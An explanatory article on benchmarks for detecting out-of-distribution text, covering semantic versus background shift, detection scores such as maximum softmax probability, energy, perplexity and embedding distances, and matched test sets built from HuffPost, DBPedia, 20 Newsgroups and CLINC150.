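# Benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar text that change the meaning and keep domain and style fixed

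## What detectors of unfamiliar text measure, and what a matched test set is

Text is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as a machine-learning system's training or reference data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. OOD detection is the task of recognising OOD inputs. For example, a bank's chat assistant might be trained to handle a few dozen kinds of request. A detector scores how unfamiliar each customer message looks and compares the score with a threshold. The assistant answers as usual if the score is below the threshold and abstains if it is above. When it abstains, it may ask the customer to rephrase or pass the conversation to a person.

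The people who build such a system rarely have a sample of the unfamiliar text it will receive, so they usually set the threshold using in-distribution text alone, at a level that lets through, for example, 95% of it. Testing the detector, however, requires both kinds of text. The easy way to make a test set is to take two existing datasets and treat one as familiar. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) did this with film reviews, using full-length amateur reviews from IMDB as in-distribution text and snippets by professional critics as OOD text. The two collections differ in length, authorship and tone, so a good result doesn't show which difference the detector picked up. A matched benchmark is a test set whose two halves share domain and style but differ in meaning. To build one, researchers first have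 to define what counts as meaning.

### Two kinds of shift

A widely used definition for text comes from Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. Suppose that a text x has a label y, such as a sentiment or an intent, and that two sets of features describe the text completely. The semantic features s depend on the label. The background features b do not. In symbols:

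p(x) = p(s) · p(b)

p(b | y) = p(b) for every label y

p(s | y) ≠ p(s)

A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of s. The clearest case is an input whose label never appeared in training, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. A background shift is a change in the distribution of b. Arora and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews and then applied to book reviews, where the words of praise stay much the same but "book" replaces "movie".

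This split is an idealisation. Arora and colleagues took it from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, in which Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) worked on DNA from unknown bacteria. They assumed "for simplicity" that the two components were independent, and conceded that an input cannot always be separated into them. In running text, it is hard to point to the words that belong to b. The two shifts also tend to occur together, so Arora and colleagues sort pairs of datasets by whichever shift they judge more prominent.

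Some researchers doubt that the line can be firm. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that "semantics" is hard to define rigorously, and prefer to define it by comparison, as the features that in-distribution data have and some chosen contrasting data lack. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe a related problem. For a classifier that has seen only dogs and vehicles, a cat is a new class if the first label means "dog", but a familiar class in an unusual form if the classifier has in effect learned "animal". A bank has the same problem when deciding whether "card problem" is one intent or six.

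The degree of difference matters as well as the kind. Near-OOD text resembles the in-distribution text, while far-OOD text plainly differs from it. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), which studies documents linked in networks, uses a language model to select both near and far classes to hold out. Relative to machine learning, for example, theory is a near topic and music is a far one.

### The scores

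Detectors score a text using a classifier's outputs, a language model's probabilities, or an embedding, which is the vector of numbers a neural network produces for the text. Papers differ on whether a high score means familiar or unfamiliar, so readers need to check which convention each paper uses.

A classifier gives each label k a raw number, the logit fₖ(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest result:

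MSP(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures how clearly one known label stands out from the rest, and a low value counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed MSP as a baseline, warned against reading it as literal confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the logits and skip the normalisation:

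E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x) / T)

Here T is a temperature, usually 1, and higher energy means less familiar. Energy depends on the overall size of the logits, chiefly the largest, while MSP depends only on the gaps between them. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give an MSP of 0.79, and so do logits of 10, 8 and 8. Their energies are −2.24 and −10.24, so the second text scores as far more familiar by energy but the same by MSP. Both are confidence scores, since they are computed from a trained classifier's outputs.

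Perplexity is the usual likelihood score. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model gives each token a probability from the tokens before it, and

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is on average, whether because of topic, spelling, register or repetition. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) gives the same definition in words. Arora and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign but still call it PPL. Their score is therefore the inverse of perplexity, which fits their rule that low scores mean out-of-distribution (OOD) text. If a model assigns two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4 and their score is 1/4. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, n, matters because the raw total falls as a text gets longer,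 which makes any long text look unfamiliar.

Embedding-distance scores start from the vector h(x). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding μₖ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, on the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. The Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form, is then

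D(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The score measures how far the text lies from the nearest class centre, giving more weight to directions in which the training embeddings hardly vary. Lee and colleagues negate it to get a confidence score. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) apply the score to text but omit the minus sign in print, although their threshold rule needs it.

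The Gaussian assumption often fails. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on the embeddings of an image classifier, and the classes did not pass. Their alternative scales every embedding to length 1, writes the result as z, and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example:

rₖ(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

This depends on how sparse the training data are near the new text. Cosine distance ranks neighbours in the same order as Euclidean distance, because the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance.

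### AUROC and FPR95

Most papers summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random out-of-distribution text as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution text. Random guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose four in-distribution texts lie at distances 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 from the reference data, and four OOD texts lie at 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60. The OOD text at 0.25 is farther away than two of the in-distribution texts, the one at 0.35 is farther than three, and the other two are farther than all four. Of the 16 pairs of one OOD text and one in-distribution text, the OOD text is farther away in 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

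AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but less useful for running one. FPR95 addresses this by measuring the false positive rate at the threshold that gives 95% recall, but papers disagree about which class is positive. Liu, Sun, Uppaal and their co-authors treat in-distribution text (or images) as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Arora and colleagues treat OOD text as positive, so their version, FAR95, is the share of in-distribution text that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD text.

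In the toy example, 95% of four texts has to be rounded up to all four, and both versions equal one half. They would differ if the farthest in-distribution text were at 0.55 instead of 0.40. The first version would then rise to three quarters, while the second would stay at one half.

Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. If 100 of 10,000 queries are OOD, a detector that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises 990 false alarms.

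### Why confidence and density part ways

Arora and colleagues' decomposition leads to a prediction about which score should detect which shift. Start from Bayes' rule and split x into its two parts:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

= p(s | y) · p(b | y) · p(y)

∝ p(s | y) · p(y)

The last step drops p(b | y) because it equals p(b), which is the same for every label and cancels when the label probabilities are normalized. An ideal classifier's MSP therefore does not change when only the background does. In contrast, the log density is log p(s) + log p(b), so a change in either term can shift it.

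The second line of the derivation also assumes that s and b are independent given the label, which the stated assumptions do not guarantee. For example, an ironic tone may be equally common in good and bad reviews, which makes it background by the definition, but praise in an ironic review indicates a bad rating. A classifier therefore has to use the tone to handle such reviews properly. The argument also does not apply to energy. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the label probabilities, so background features can affect the energy this way.

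Arora and colleagues illustrated the prediction with a simulation in which they knew the true label probabilities and density, so estimation error could not affect the comparison. Each point has 200 dimensions and comes from one of two equally likely Gaussian clusters, one per label. One cluster's centre is 1 in every semantic dimension, and the other's is −1. Both centres are 0 in every background dimension.

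The semantic-shift experiment used 40 semantic and 160 background dimensions. It varied the overlap between in-distribution and OOD semantic features in steps of 10%, averaging 20 trials per step. With complete overlap there is no shift, and the confidence and density scores both perform at chance. Both improve as the overlap shrinks, and are close to perfect at zero overlap. In between, the density score generally does worse because the 160 background dimensions add random variation to it but no information about the shift.

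To simulate background shift, Arora and colleagues moved both clusters by the same amount along every background dimension and varied how many of the 200 dimensions were background. Detection by density improved with larger shifts, but detection by confidence did not, because the optimal classifier gives the background dimensions zero weight. The simulation was built to satisfy the decomposition, so it isn't evidence that real text behaves this way, but they found mostly the same division between the two methods on real dataset pairs.

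A density score can make OOD data look more familiar than in-distribution data. Zhang and Wischik give the example of a normal distribution fitted with variance 1, then tested on data with the same mean and a tiny variance. The expected log-density is a constant minus 1/2 for in-distribution data and nearly the constant itself for the OOD data, so the OOD data score higher. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem in DNA, where the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on a background statistic, its proportion of the letters G and C. Likelihood separated known from new bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626.

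To fix this, they trained a second model on randomly corrupted sequences, which keep the background statistics but lose the finer patterns, and subtracted its log-likelihood from that of the first. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) applies the method to dialogue queries, using random word substitutions as the corruption.

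Embedding distances have no fixed place in this scheme, because what they measure depends on which features the network kept in its embedding. Arora and colleagues did not test any. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier could tell cats from trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The experiment used images, but the reasoning applies to any classifier. It also applies to confidence scores, since the logits are computed from the same embedding. Arora and colleagues' result about semantic features holds for an ideal classifier, but a trained one may have learned only some of those features.

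### What a matched benchmark holds fixed

On the film-review test described at the start, Hendrycks and Gimpel's MSP baseline reached an AUROC of 0.94. Both halves of the test are film reviews, so they differ mostly in background. A matched benchmark has to keep the background fixed and change the meaning instead.

Yang and colleagues built a matched test set for images. ImageNet is a large photograph collection, and most classifiers learn from a subset with 1,000 classes. The team took OOD images from other classes in the full collection, so the familiar and OOD images were collected the same way. They removed any class that contained a training class or fell inside one, then spent 20 hours picking classes that a person could tell apart from the training classes. That left 31,807 images in 637 classes. On this set, newer detectors gained very little over MSP, and their scores shifted more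 than MSP's did under changes that preserve the label, such as redrawing a photograph as a sketch.

For text, the list of things to hold fixed is longer than it looks:

- the source, because websites and datasets leave their own formatting and stock phrases;
- the period, because names and events date a text;
- the length, which affects some scores directly;
- the register, from formal prose to chat;
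- the population of authors, who bring their own spelling and habits of phrasing.

The content that decides the label must change enough that no supported label fits. A request to "freeze" a card is not a useful OOD example if the assistant already handles requests to "block" one. Matching is never complete, so it is useful to check for leftover cues with a surface baseline, a simple classifier trained on word counts, length or punctuation.

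Suppose the bank's assistant supports only lost cards and balance enquiries. "I lost my card yesterday, can you block it?" is in-distribution. A sentence from a film review would be OOD, and almost any detector could flag it by its vocabulary or because it isn't a question. "I lost my job yesterday, can you defer repayments?" is a matched OOD query because the same customer could have typed it into the same window, with the same tone and number of words. It is also an in-domain out-of-scope request, meaning that it is about banking but none of the assistant's intents covers it. A detector could still flag it from the words "job" and "repayments" alone. The OOD query "I found my card yesterday, can you unblock it?" removes most of those clues, since it differs from the in-distribution query only in the words "found" and "unblock".

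## Topics held out of one corpus: news headlines, Wikipedia entries and newsgroup posts

A corpus with topic labels is easy to turn into a matched test. Researchers train a classifier on some of the topics and use the others as OOD text, so both sets come from the same source. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this in 2016 with three collections. They left out five of the 20 online discussion groups in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 messages. They also left out two of the eight subjects in one collection of Reuters news stories and 12 of the 52 in another.

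Their MSP baseline reached an AUROC of 75 on the newsgroups, and of 92 and 95 on the two Reuters collections. (AUROC is in percent from here on, so 50 is chance.) The newsgroup score may be lower because some of the 20 groups cover related topics. Several deal with computing, for example, so a group that the researchers left out of the training data may closely resemble one they kept. Poor classification is a less likely explanation, since the newsgroup classifier mislabelled about 7% of familiar messages, much the same as the classifier for the larger Reuters collection.

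### Perplexity and confidence on real pairs of datasets

Arora and colleagues used the same protocol to test their prediction that confidence scores are better at detecting semantic shift and density scores at detecting background shift. Their first split uses articles from HuffPost, a US news site. Misra (2022) describes this collection in *News Category Dataset*. It includes each article's headline, category, date, authors and a short description. Arora and colleagues treated the five most frequent categories as in-distribution and the other 36 as OOD. Their second split uses DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia entries in 14 non-overlapping classes. They treated the four lowest-numbered classes as in-distribution and the other ten as OOD.

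To compute MSP, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the in-distribution labels. For perplexity, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a text-generating model of about the same size, on the in-distribution text. They ran the same two detectors on 12 pairs of datasets that share a task but differ in source. Some pairs contain reviews to classify as positive or negative, and the others are for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the AUROC for the two topic splits and three of the 12 background pairs.

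| In-distribution | OOD | Perplexity | MSP | Word-count "oracle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost, top five categories | HuffPost, other 36 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
| DBPedia, first four classes | DBPedia, other ten | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 98.7 | 57.5 | 99.8 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| MNLI (inference, ten genres) | RTE (inference, another domain) | 68.0 | 76.5 | 96.7 |

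MSP beat perplexity on both topic splits, by 18.7 points on HuffPost and 13.4 on DBPedia. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, in which the source changed but the labels stayed the same. It separated Yelp reviews from film-review sentences almost perfectly, while MSP was not far above chance.

The exception is MNLI against RTE. MNLI already covers ten genres, so a language model fine-tuned on it may not give text from a new source much higher perplexity. Results for a third inference dataset, SNLI, fit this explanation: perplexity scored 96.7 with SNLI as the familiar text and MNLI as the OOD text, but only 75.7 the other way round. RTE also merges two of MNLI's three labels into one, so the shift isn't purely in background.

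MSP did poorly at detecting background shift. The SST-2 classifier was confident about the Yelp reviews because it could classify them, getting 94.4% of them right compared with 93.8% of its own test sentences. MSP's result is a failure if the goal is to flag every text from a new source, but not if the system should abstain only when it is likely to be wrong. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a shift is mostly background, adapting the classifier to the new domain may be a better use of effort than detecting the shift.

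The evidence for the semantic half of the prediction is thinner than for the background half because it comes from two pairs of datasets. The comparison also covers only one confidence score and one likelihood score, with no embedding distances. The HuffPost result was largely unchanged with larger versions of both models. But on IMDB against Yelp, the larger classifier closed the gap with perplexity, and Arora and colleagues suspect it had learned some background features.

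The ranking on DBPedia also depends on the metric. MSP had a higher AUROC than perplexity, but at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD entries, perplexity wrongly flagged 78.3% of the familiar ones and MSP flagged even more. On HuffPost, perplexity wrongly flagged 88.5% of the familiar headlines at that threshold, and a system that asked for help that often would be of little use.

### Moving categories out of the training set

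Arora and colleagues also varied the size of each shift. For semantic shift, they began with the 40 most frequent HuffPost categories in-distribution and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. MSP improved as more categories moved, while perplexity changed less. For background shift, they appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to the SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia for the in-distribution half and online comments for the OOD half. Perplexity improved as the added text got longer, and MSP changed less. Both results match the simulation described earlier, although the paper gives them only as curves, without numerical values.

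Moving categories out also leaves the classifier with fewer labels, which confounds the category experiment. A classifier with 40 HuffPost labels has to choose between some that mean almost the same thing. If it splits its probability between two of them, MSP is low even though the text is familiar. This should happen less often with ten labels, so part of MSP's improvement could come from fewer low scores on in-distribution text.

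In a similar experiment, Li, Li and colleagues (2021, *kFolden*) got a less encouraging result. They trained RoBERTa on some of ten Reuters topics, set an MSP threshold on validation data, and measured the share of stories on the remaining topics that the detector wrongly accepted. It accepted 37% when one topic was held out and 58% when eight were. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because an error rate at one threshold and an AUROC measure different things, but a larger semantic shift did not make this detector safer to use.

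### What the word-count oracle measures

The last column of the table comes from what Arora and colleagues call an oracle, a logistic regression on a bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order. They trained it on 80% of the test data, with labels marking which texts were OOD, and measured its AUROC on the other 20%. A real detector has no such labels, so they used the oracle to estimate an upper bound on detection performance.

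The oracle can't be a true upper bound, because MSP beats it on HuffPost by 6.9 points. The oracle is trained with labels for which texts are OOD, but it has to learn the significance of every word from the test set. If "cardiologist" appears only in the last 20% of the texts, the oracle can't use it. RoBERTa was pretrained on far more text, which lets the classifier connect "cardiologist" with "doctor", and it was fine-tuned on the whole in-distribution training set. A stronger model trained with the oracle's labels would probably beat both.

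The oracle, which classifies text by word counts, is more useful as a surface baseline. It separated 13 of the 14 pairs almost perfectly, scoring at least 96.7 on each, and HuffPost was the exception. This suggests that the two halves of HuffPost share much of their vocabulary. However, if the inputs were headlines of about ten words, the oracle would have few words to count even if the vocabularies differed.

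The 99.6 on DBPedia means that vocabulary alone almost completely separates the first four classes from the rest, but the score isn't enough to tell which words separate them. An entry about a plant is likely to name its genus, and one about a village its district. Such words belong to the change in meaning that the split is supposed to create. The entries may also follow templates, with stock phrases for each class that have little to do with meaning, and those phrases would be an artifact. Distinguishing the two would require inspecting the weights that the regression gives to each word, or training it again with the topical words masked.

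MSP scored almost 11 points below 99.6 and perplexity 24 points below, so the task is harder for a detector than that figure suggests. The words contain enough information to separate the halves, but a detector that has never seen the ten OOD classes has had no examples from which to learn which words distinguish them.

### Eight detectors on newsgroups and reviews

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, compared a wider range of scores, including two that use the embedding. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for each task five times with different random seeds and applied eight detectors to it. MSP, energy and nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) work as described earlier. The other five are:

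- ReAct, which cuts off unusually large activations inside the network before scoring the text;
- GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradients in the classification layer;
- KL-matching, which compares the classifier's probabilities for a text with the average probabilities for each class;
- DICE, which keeps only a selected subset of the network's weights;
- ViM, which combines the embedding with the logits.

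For semantic shift, Baran and colleagues divided 20 Newsgroups into Computer, Sports and Politics, with four or five newsgroups in each. They trained on one of the three and treated each of the other two in turn as OOD, which gives six splits. For background shift, they paired IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp in the same way. The table shows averages over each set of six splits, calculated from their results.

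| Detector | Newsgroup topics, mean AUROC | Range | Review corpora, mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 98.1 | 97.3–98.6 | 91.2 | 80.1–99.0 |
| KNN | 96.6 | 95.3–97.6 | 92.3 | 84.7–98.5 |
| Energy | 95.7 | 93.4–97.0 | 81.3 | 74.9–91.5 |
| ReAct | 95.6 | 93.3–96.9 | 81.7 | 75.3–91.7 |
| GradNorm | 95.2 | 92.9–96.8 | 72.2 | 61.3–86.1 |
| MSP | 93.0 | 89.8–95.7 | 81.9 | 75.7–91.6 |
| KL-matching | 78.2 | 72.3–82.8 | 49.7 | 32.0–61.2 |
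| DICE | 53.3 | 34.6–63.9 | 47.8 | 26.8–84.6 |

The detectors ranked in the same order in all six newsgroup splits, except that energy and ReAct tied in one. The order varied more on the reviews, where KNN came first in three pairs and ViM in the other three. Energy, ReAct and GradNorm beat MSP on the newsgroups but not on the reviews, where GradNorm was almost ten points worse than MSP.

Baran and colleagues conclude that background shift was particularly challenging for most of the methods. Matched benchmarks, however, are built on the idea that a new meaning in a familiar setting should be the hard case. The data partly explain this result, because computing, sport and politics are far apart as topics, whereas the review corpora all contain people's opinions of things they have watched or bought. The comparison therefore varies the size of the shift as well as its type.

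Baran and colleagues also tested a semantic shift between closer topics. They merged the most similar HuffPost categories, which left 17, then trained on the seven largest and held out the other ten. KNN did best, with an AUROC of 80.1, ahead of ViM at 79.9, energy at 77.6 and MSP at 74.2. Five of the eight detectors (KNN, ViM, energy, ReAct and MSP) did worse on this semantic shift than their average on the reviews, and the two best lost more than 11 points each.

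The choice of detectors matters too. All eight depend on a classifier that, in the review tests, was trained only to tell praise from complaint. It can learn that task while keeping little information about whether a review describes a film or a restaurant. Baran and colleagues did not test perplexity, which needs no such classifier. With SST-2 as the familiar text and Yelp as the OOD text, their best score was 87.8, from KNN, while Arora and colleagues reported 98.7 for perplexity.

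That comparison is rough, because even the same detector scored differently in the two studies. On the same pair, with the same type of RoBERTa model, MSP scored 57.5 for Arora and colleagues and 75.7 for Baran and colleagues. Its scores were 2.7 to 18.2 points higher in the second study across all six review pairs. Arora and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the training data), while Baran and colleagues allowed up to 100 and stopped early when performance levelled off. The two teams also drew their test sets differently. A lead of three or four points over a number from another paper is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better.

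The *kFolden* paper adds a case in which MSP detected a change of source fairly well. The in-distribution texts came from Yahoo! Answers, a question-and-answer site, and the OOD texts were news articles on the same five subjects, such as health and sport. MSP scored 85.0. Part of the shift may be semantic, since the two sources may file different content under "health". But the result shows that MSP can detect a shift even when the label names stay the same.

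### What scrambled headlines reveal

Baran and colleagues replaced the words in each HuffPost headline with words drawn at random from the same category, keeping the number of words the same. The test bears on what "detecting a new topic" means, because a scrambled in-distribution headline is nonsense made of familiar vocabulary. Any human reader would reject such a headline, but the detectors mostly did not. KNN scored 67.6, MSP 59.0 and KL-matching 50.6.

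When Baran and colleagues scrambled the held-out categories instead, detection became easier than on the real headlines. KNN's score rose from 80.1 to 88.7 and MSP's from 74.2 to 80.5. They take this to mean that pretrained language models still tend to behave like bag-of-words models in text classification.

This limits what any held-out-topic test can establish. A new topic brings new words, so a detector can do well by detecting the new words without representing what the sentence says. That may be enough for sorting news, where topic and vocabulary go together, but it would not be enough for the bank's assistant, which has to distinguish a lost card from a found one.

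### Where the topic boundary falls

The same corpus can make a very easy or a very hard test, depending on which topics the researchers hold out. Published results for MSP on 20 Newsgroups range from near chance to almost 96.

Li and colleagues built the hardest version of the newsgroup test. They sorted the 20 groups under six broad subjects, such as computing and religion, and trained RoBERTa to predict the subject from posts in 11 of the groups. The other nine served as OOD text. MSP scored 57.4 and Mahalanobis distance 58.2. Hendrycks and Gimpel's split, which removed five of the 20 groups, gave 75. Baran and colleagues held out whole subjects at a time, and MSP scored between 89.8 and 95.7. Besides holding out different groups, the three studies used different labels, and not all used the same classifier. But Li and Baran both used RoBERTa, and their MSP scores differ by more than 30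 points.

It is debatable whether 57.4 is a bad result. Li and colleagues class their split as a non-semantic shift because the OOD posts fall under the same six labels as the training posts. A classifier that has learned the label "computing" can correctly apply that label to posts from a hardware newsgroup it has never seen. Under Arora and colleagues' definition, the hardware group is a new class only if the labels are newsgroups rather than subjects.

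Li and colleagues also held out topics from AG News, a collection with the labels World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. MSP scored 65.5 when the OOD labels were U.S., Europe, Italia, and Software and Development, and 82.5 when they were Entertainment, Health, Top Stories and Music Feeds. They attribute the difference to the second set of labels being more distinct from the training labels.

The topics in the harder version overlap. A report on a French election could reasonably appear under World or Europe, and most articles about software are also about technology. A detector that scores such an article as familiar is not making a mistake. The easier version also has this problem, since "Top Stories" describes an article's prominence and not its subject. The ten Reuters topics include corn, grain and wheat, so some splits would put grain in one half and wheat in the other.

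### Background differences inside one corpus

Taking the familiar and unfamiliar text from one corpus removes the most obvious background difference, but many others can remain. Arora and colleagues trained on one of five MNLI genres and tested on another, keeping the task and labels the same. Perplexity beat MSP in all 20 pairings. MSP's AUROC stayed between 45 and 59 throughout, while perplexity scored 92.7 when travel writing was the familiar text and telephone conversations were the unfamiliar text. A single corpus can therefore contain differences of style that a language model picks up easily, so a split by topic keeps the background fixed only if style and topic are unrelated.

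The first complication in the HuffPost data is that similar categories fall on opposite sides of the split. The five largest categories in Misra's count are Politics, Wellness, Entertainment, Travel, and Style & Beauty. Misra counted a later version of the dataset, with 42 categories, but only about 10,000 of its 210,000 headlines date from after May 2018, so the top five in Arora and colleagues' version were almost certainly the same. That puts Wellness on the familiar side and Healthy Living, with 6,694 articles, on the OOD side, although an article about sleep could belong to either category. The label list in *Text Classification*, a notebook by a user of the dataset, also has Style as a separate category from Style & Beauty, so those two are also on opposite sides.

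These near-duplicates lower the best score that a sensible detector can get, though probably not by much. Healthy Living makes up less than 6% of the articles outside the top five. If a detector could not tell it from the in-distribution text but was perfect on everything else, its AUROC would still be about 97. No detector scored far above 80 even after Baran and colleagues merged similar categories, which also suggests that the effect is small.

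More broadly, many HuffPost categories are sections of a website rather than topics. For example, Good News is defined by tone and Latino Voices by community. An article about an immigration bill might appear under Latino Voices or Politics, and its headline may not indicate which. Arts, Arts & Culture, and Culture & Arts are three separate categories. Even with the merged categories, Baran and colleagues' classifier assigned only 82.4% of familiar headlines to the correct category out of seven. If ten words are often too few to identify which familiar category an article belongs to, they will also often be too few to determine whether it belongs to any of them.

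The time period isn't fixed either. Misra found that the site's focus moved from wellness, parenting and beauty in 2013 to politics, world news and entertainment in 2017. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of changes in data over time, keeps only the 11 HuffPost categories that appear in every year from 2012 to 2022. Some categories may be missing from later years because there are few articles after May 2018.

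Events also affect the text of news articles. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (Anglade, Lehalle and Massy, 2026) used embeddings to track storylines in HuffPost articles from 2012 to 2018, and its estimates rose and fell in line with known historical events. A detector could therefore flag an article because of the names and events in it, and the benchmark would count this as recognising a new topic.

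Misra doesn't give the years in which each category was in use, so the documentation doesn't show whether this affects the overlapping pairs. If HuffPost replaced Wellness with Healthy Living at some point, the two would differ in date but hardly at all in meaning, and the benchmark would reward a detector for picking up differences in date. Every record in the dataset includes its date, so a count by category and year would show whether this happened. Researchers could also remove much of the problem by drawing both halves of the test from the same years.

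Length is less of a concern, at least for headlines. In Baran and colleagues' split, familiar headlines average 9.95 words and held-out headlines 9.77. The short descriptions vary more in length across categories, according to Misra, so adding them to the input could introduce a length cue. Arora and colleagues describe their input only as HuffPost news data, so it is unclear whether they included the descriptions.

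Newsgroup posts differ more in length between topics. Those in Baran and colleagues' Politics group average 407 words, against 219 for Computer and 224 for Sports. Length can't be the main reason for the high scores, though, because ViM still scored 97.7 and 98.5 on the two splits between Computer and Sports, whose posts are almost the same length.

The layout of the posts is a more serious worry. A newsgroup message in its original form begins with header lines, which can include the group's name. It often quotes the message it is answering, which repeats the words of other people in the same group, and it may end with a signature that can identify a regular contributor or an employer. All of this could help a detector tell one group from another, even though it isn't part of what the message itself says.

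Baran and colleagues left out a fourth category, "misc", because of possible data leakage, but they don't say whether they removed headers, signatures or quotations from the rest. These cues could therefore explain part of their scores in the high 90s. Running the detectors on the message text alone, and then on only the headers, signatures and quotations, would directly measure how much these cues contribute.

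## Out-of-scope queries written by the same crowd workers: CLINC150

Researchers who hold out topics have to accept whatever text the corpus contains, including its headers, dates and overlapping categories. They can avoid this by commissioning the out-of-scope text. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers, who do short tasks online, to write both requests that a chat assistant supports and requests that it doesn't. They didn't name the dataset, but others call it CLINC150, according to *oos-eval*, the repository where Clinc, the company behind the dataset, publishes the files.

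### How the team collected the queries

CLINC150 has 22,500 in-scope queries covering 150 intents, 15 in each of ten domains such as banking, travel, and kitchen and dining. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Crowd workers first completed "scoping" tasks, writing questions and commands about a subject as they would put them to an AI assistant, and the team sorted the results into intents by hand. To get more queries for each intent, the team asked workers to rephrase an existing query or respond to a scenario, such as needing to book a flight.

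The out-of-scope part has 1,200 queries: 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Some are queries that workers wrote for one of the 150 intents but that matched none of them. Workers wrote the rest in new scoping and scenario tasks, with prompts based on subjects found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. No prompt contributed more than four queries, which kept a few prompts from filling the set with a handful of subjects. Larson and colleagues criticize tests made from held-out classes for covering too few subjects. The out-of-scope queries include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

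Only about 69% of the queries written for the out-of-scope prompts were out of scope. The others presumably matched one of the intents by accident, since 150 intents cover much of what people ask an assistant. At that rate, collecting 1,200 out-of-scope queries from prompts alone would take about 1,740 attempts, and someone who knew all 150 intents would have to check each one. If the checkers missed 5% of the roughly 540 accidental matches, about 27 supported requests would end up among the out-of-scope queries, making up 2% of them.

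### Matched in style, but not in subject

Collecting the in-scope and out-of-scope queries with the same method fixes much of the background. The same kind of people wrote both sets as short requests to an imagined assistant, and the out-of-scope queries that began as mistakes came from the same tasks as the in-scope ones. The team also lowercased all the text and removed final punctuation, so a detector can't use a question mark as a cue.

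The in-scope and out-of-scope queries aren't perfectly matched. Larson and colleagues list rephrasing tasks for the in-scope queries but not for the out-of-scope ones, so an in-scope test query may have close paraphrases in the training data. They also kept all of a worker's in-scope queries in one split but divided the out-of-scope queries by prompt. A worker whose in-scope queries are in the training set could therefore have written an out-of-scope test query, which would, if anything, make that query look more familiar.

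The procedure does not match out-of-scope queries to in-scope ones by subject. The out-of-scope prompts were not spread across the ten domains, and checking removes fewer queries on distant subjects. The team would have to discard most requests about bank accounts, because they would fit one of the 15 banking intents, but hardly any about volcanoes.

Larson and colleagues describe the out-of-scope queries as "often similar in topic" to the in-scope ones. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues checked this for two of the ten domains in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021). Of 100 out-of-scope queries in the validation set, four were related to Banking and none to Credit cards. If the queries were spread evenly over the ten domains, about 20 would have been related to these two.

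The sample is small and, with up to four queries per prompt, could come from as few as 25 prompts. The test set does contain at least one credit-card query, "what is the cashback rate for my credit card". Zhang and colleagues report nothing about the other eight domains, some of which may have out-of-scope queries closer to supported requests. For example, "create a contact labeled mom" is close to the supported request "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way".

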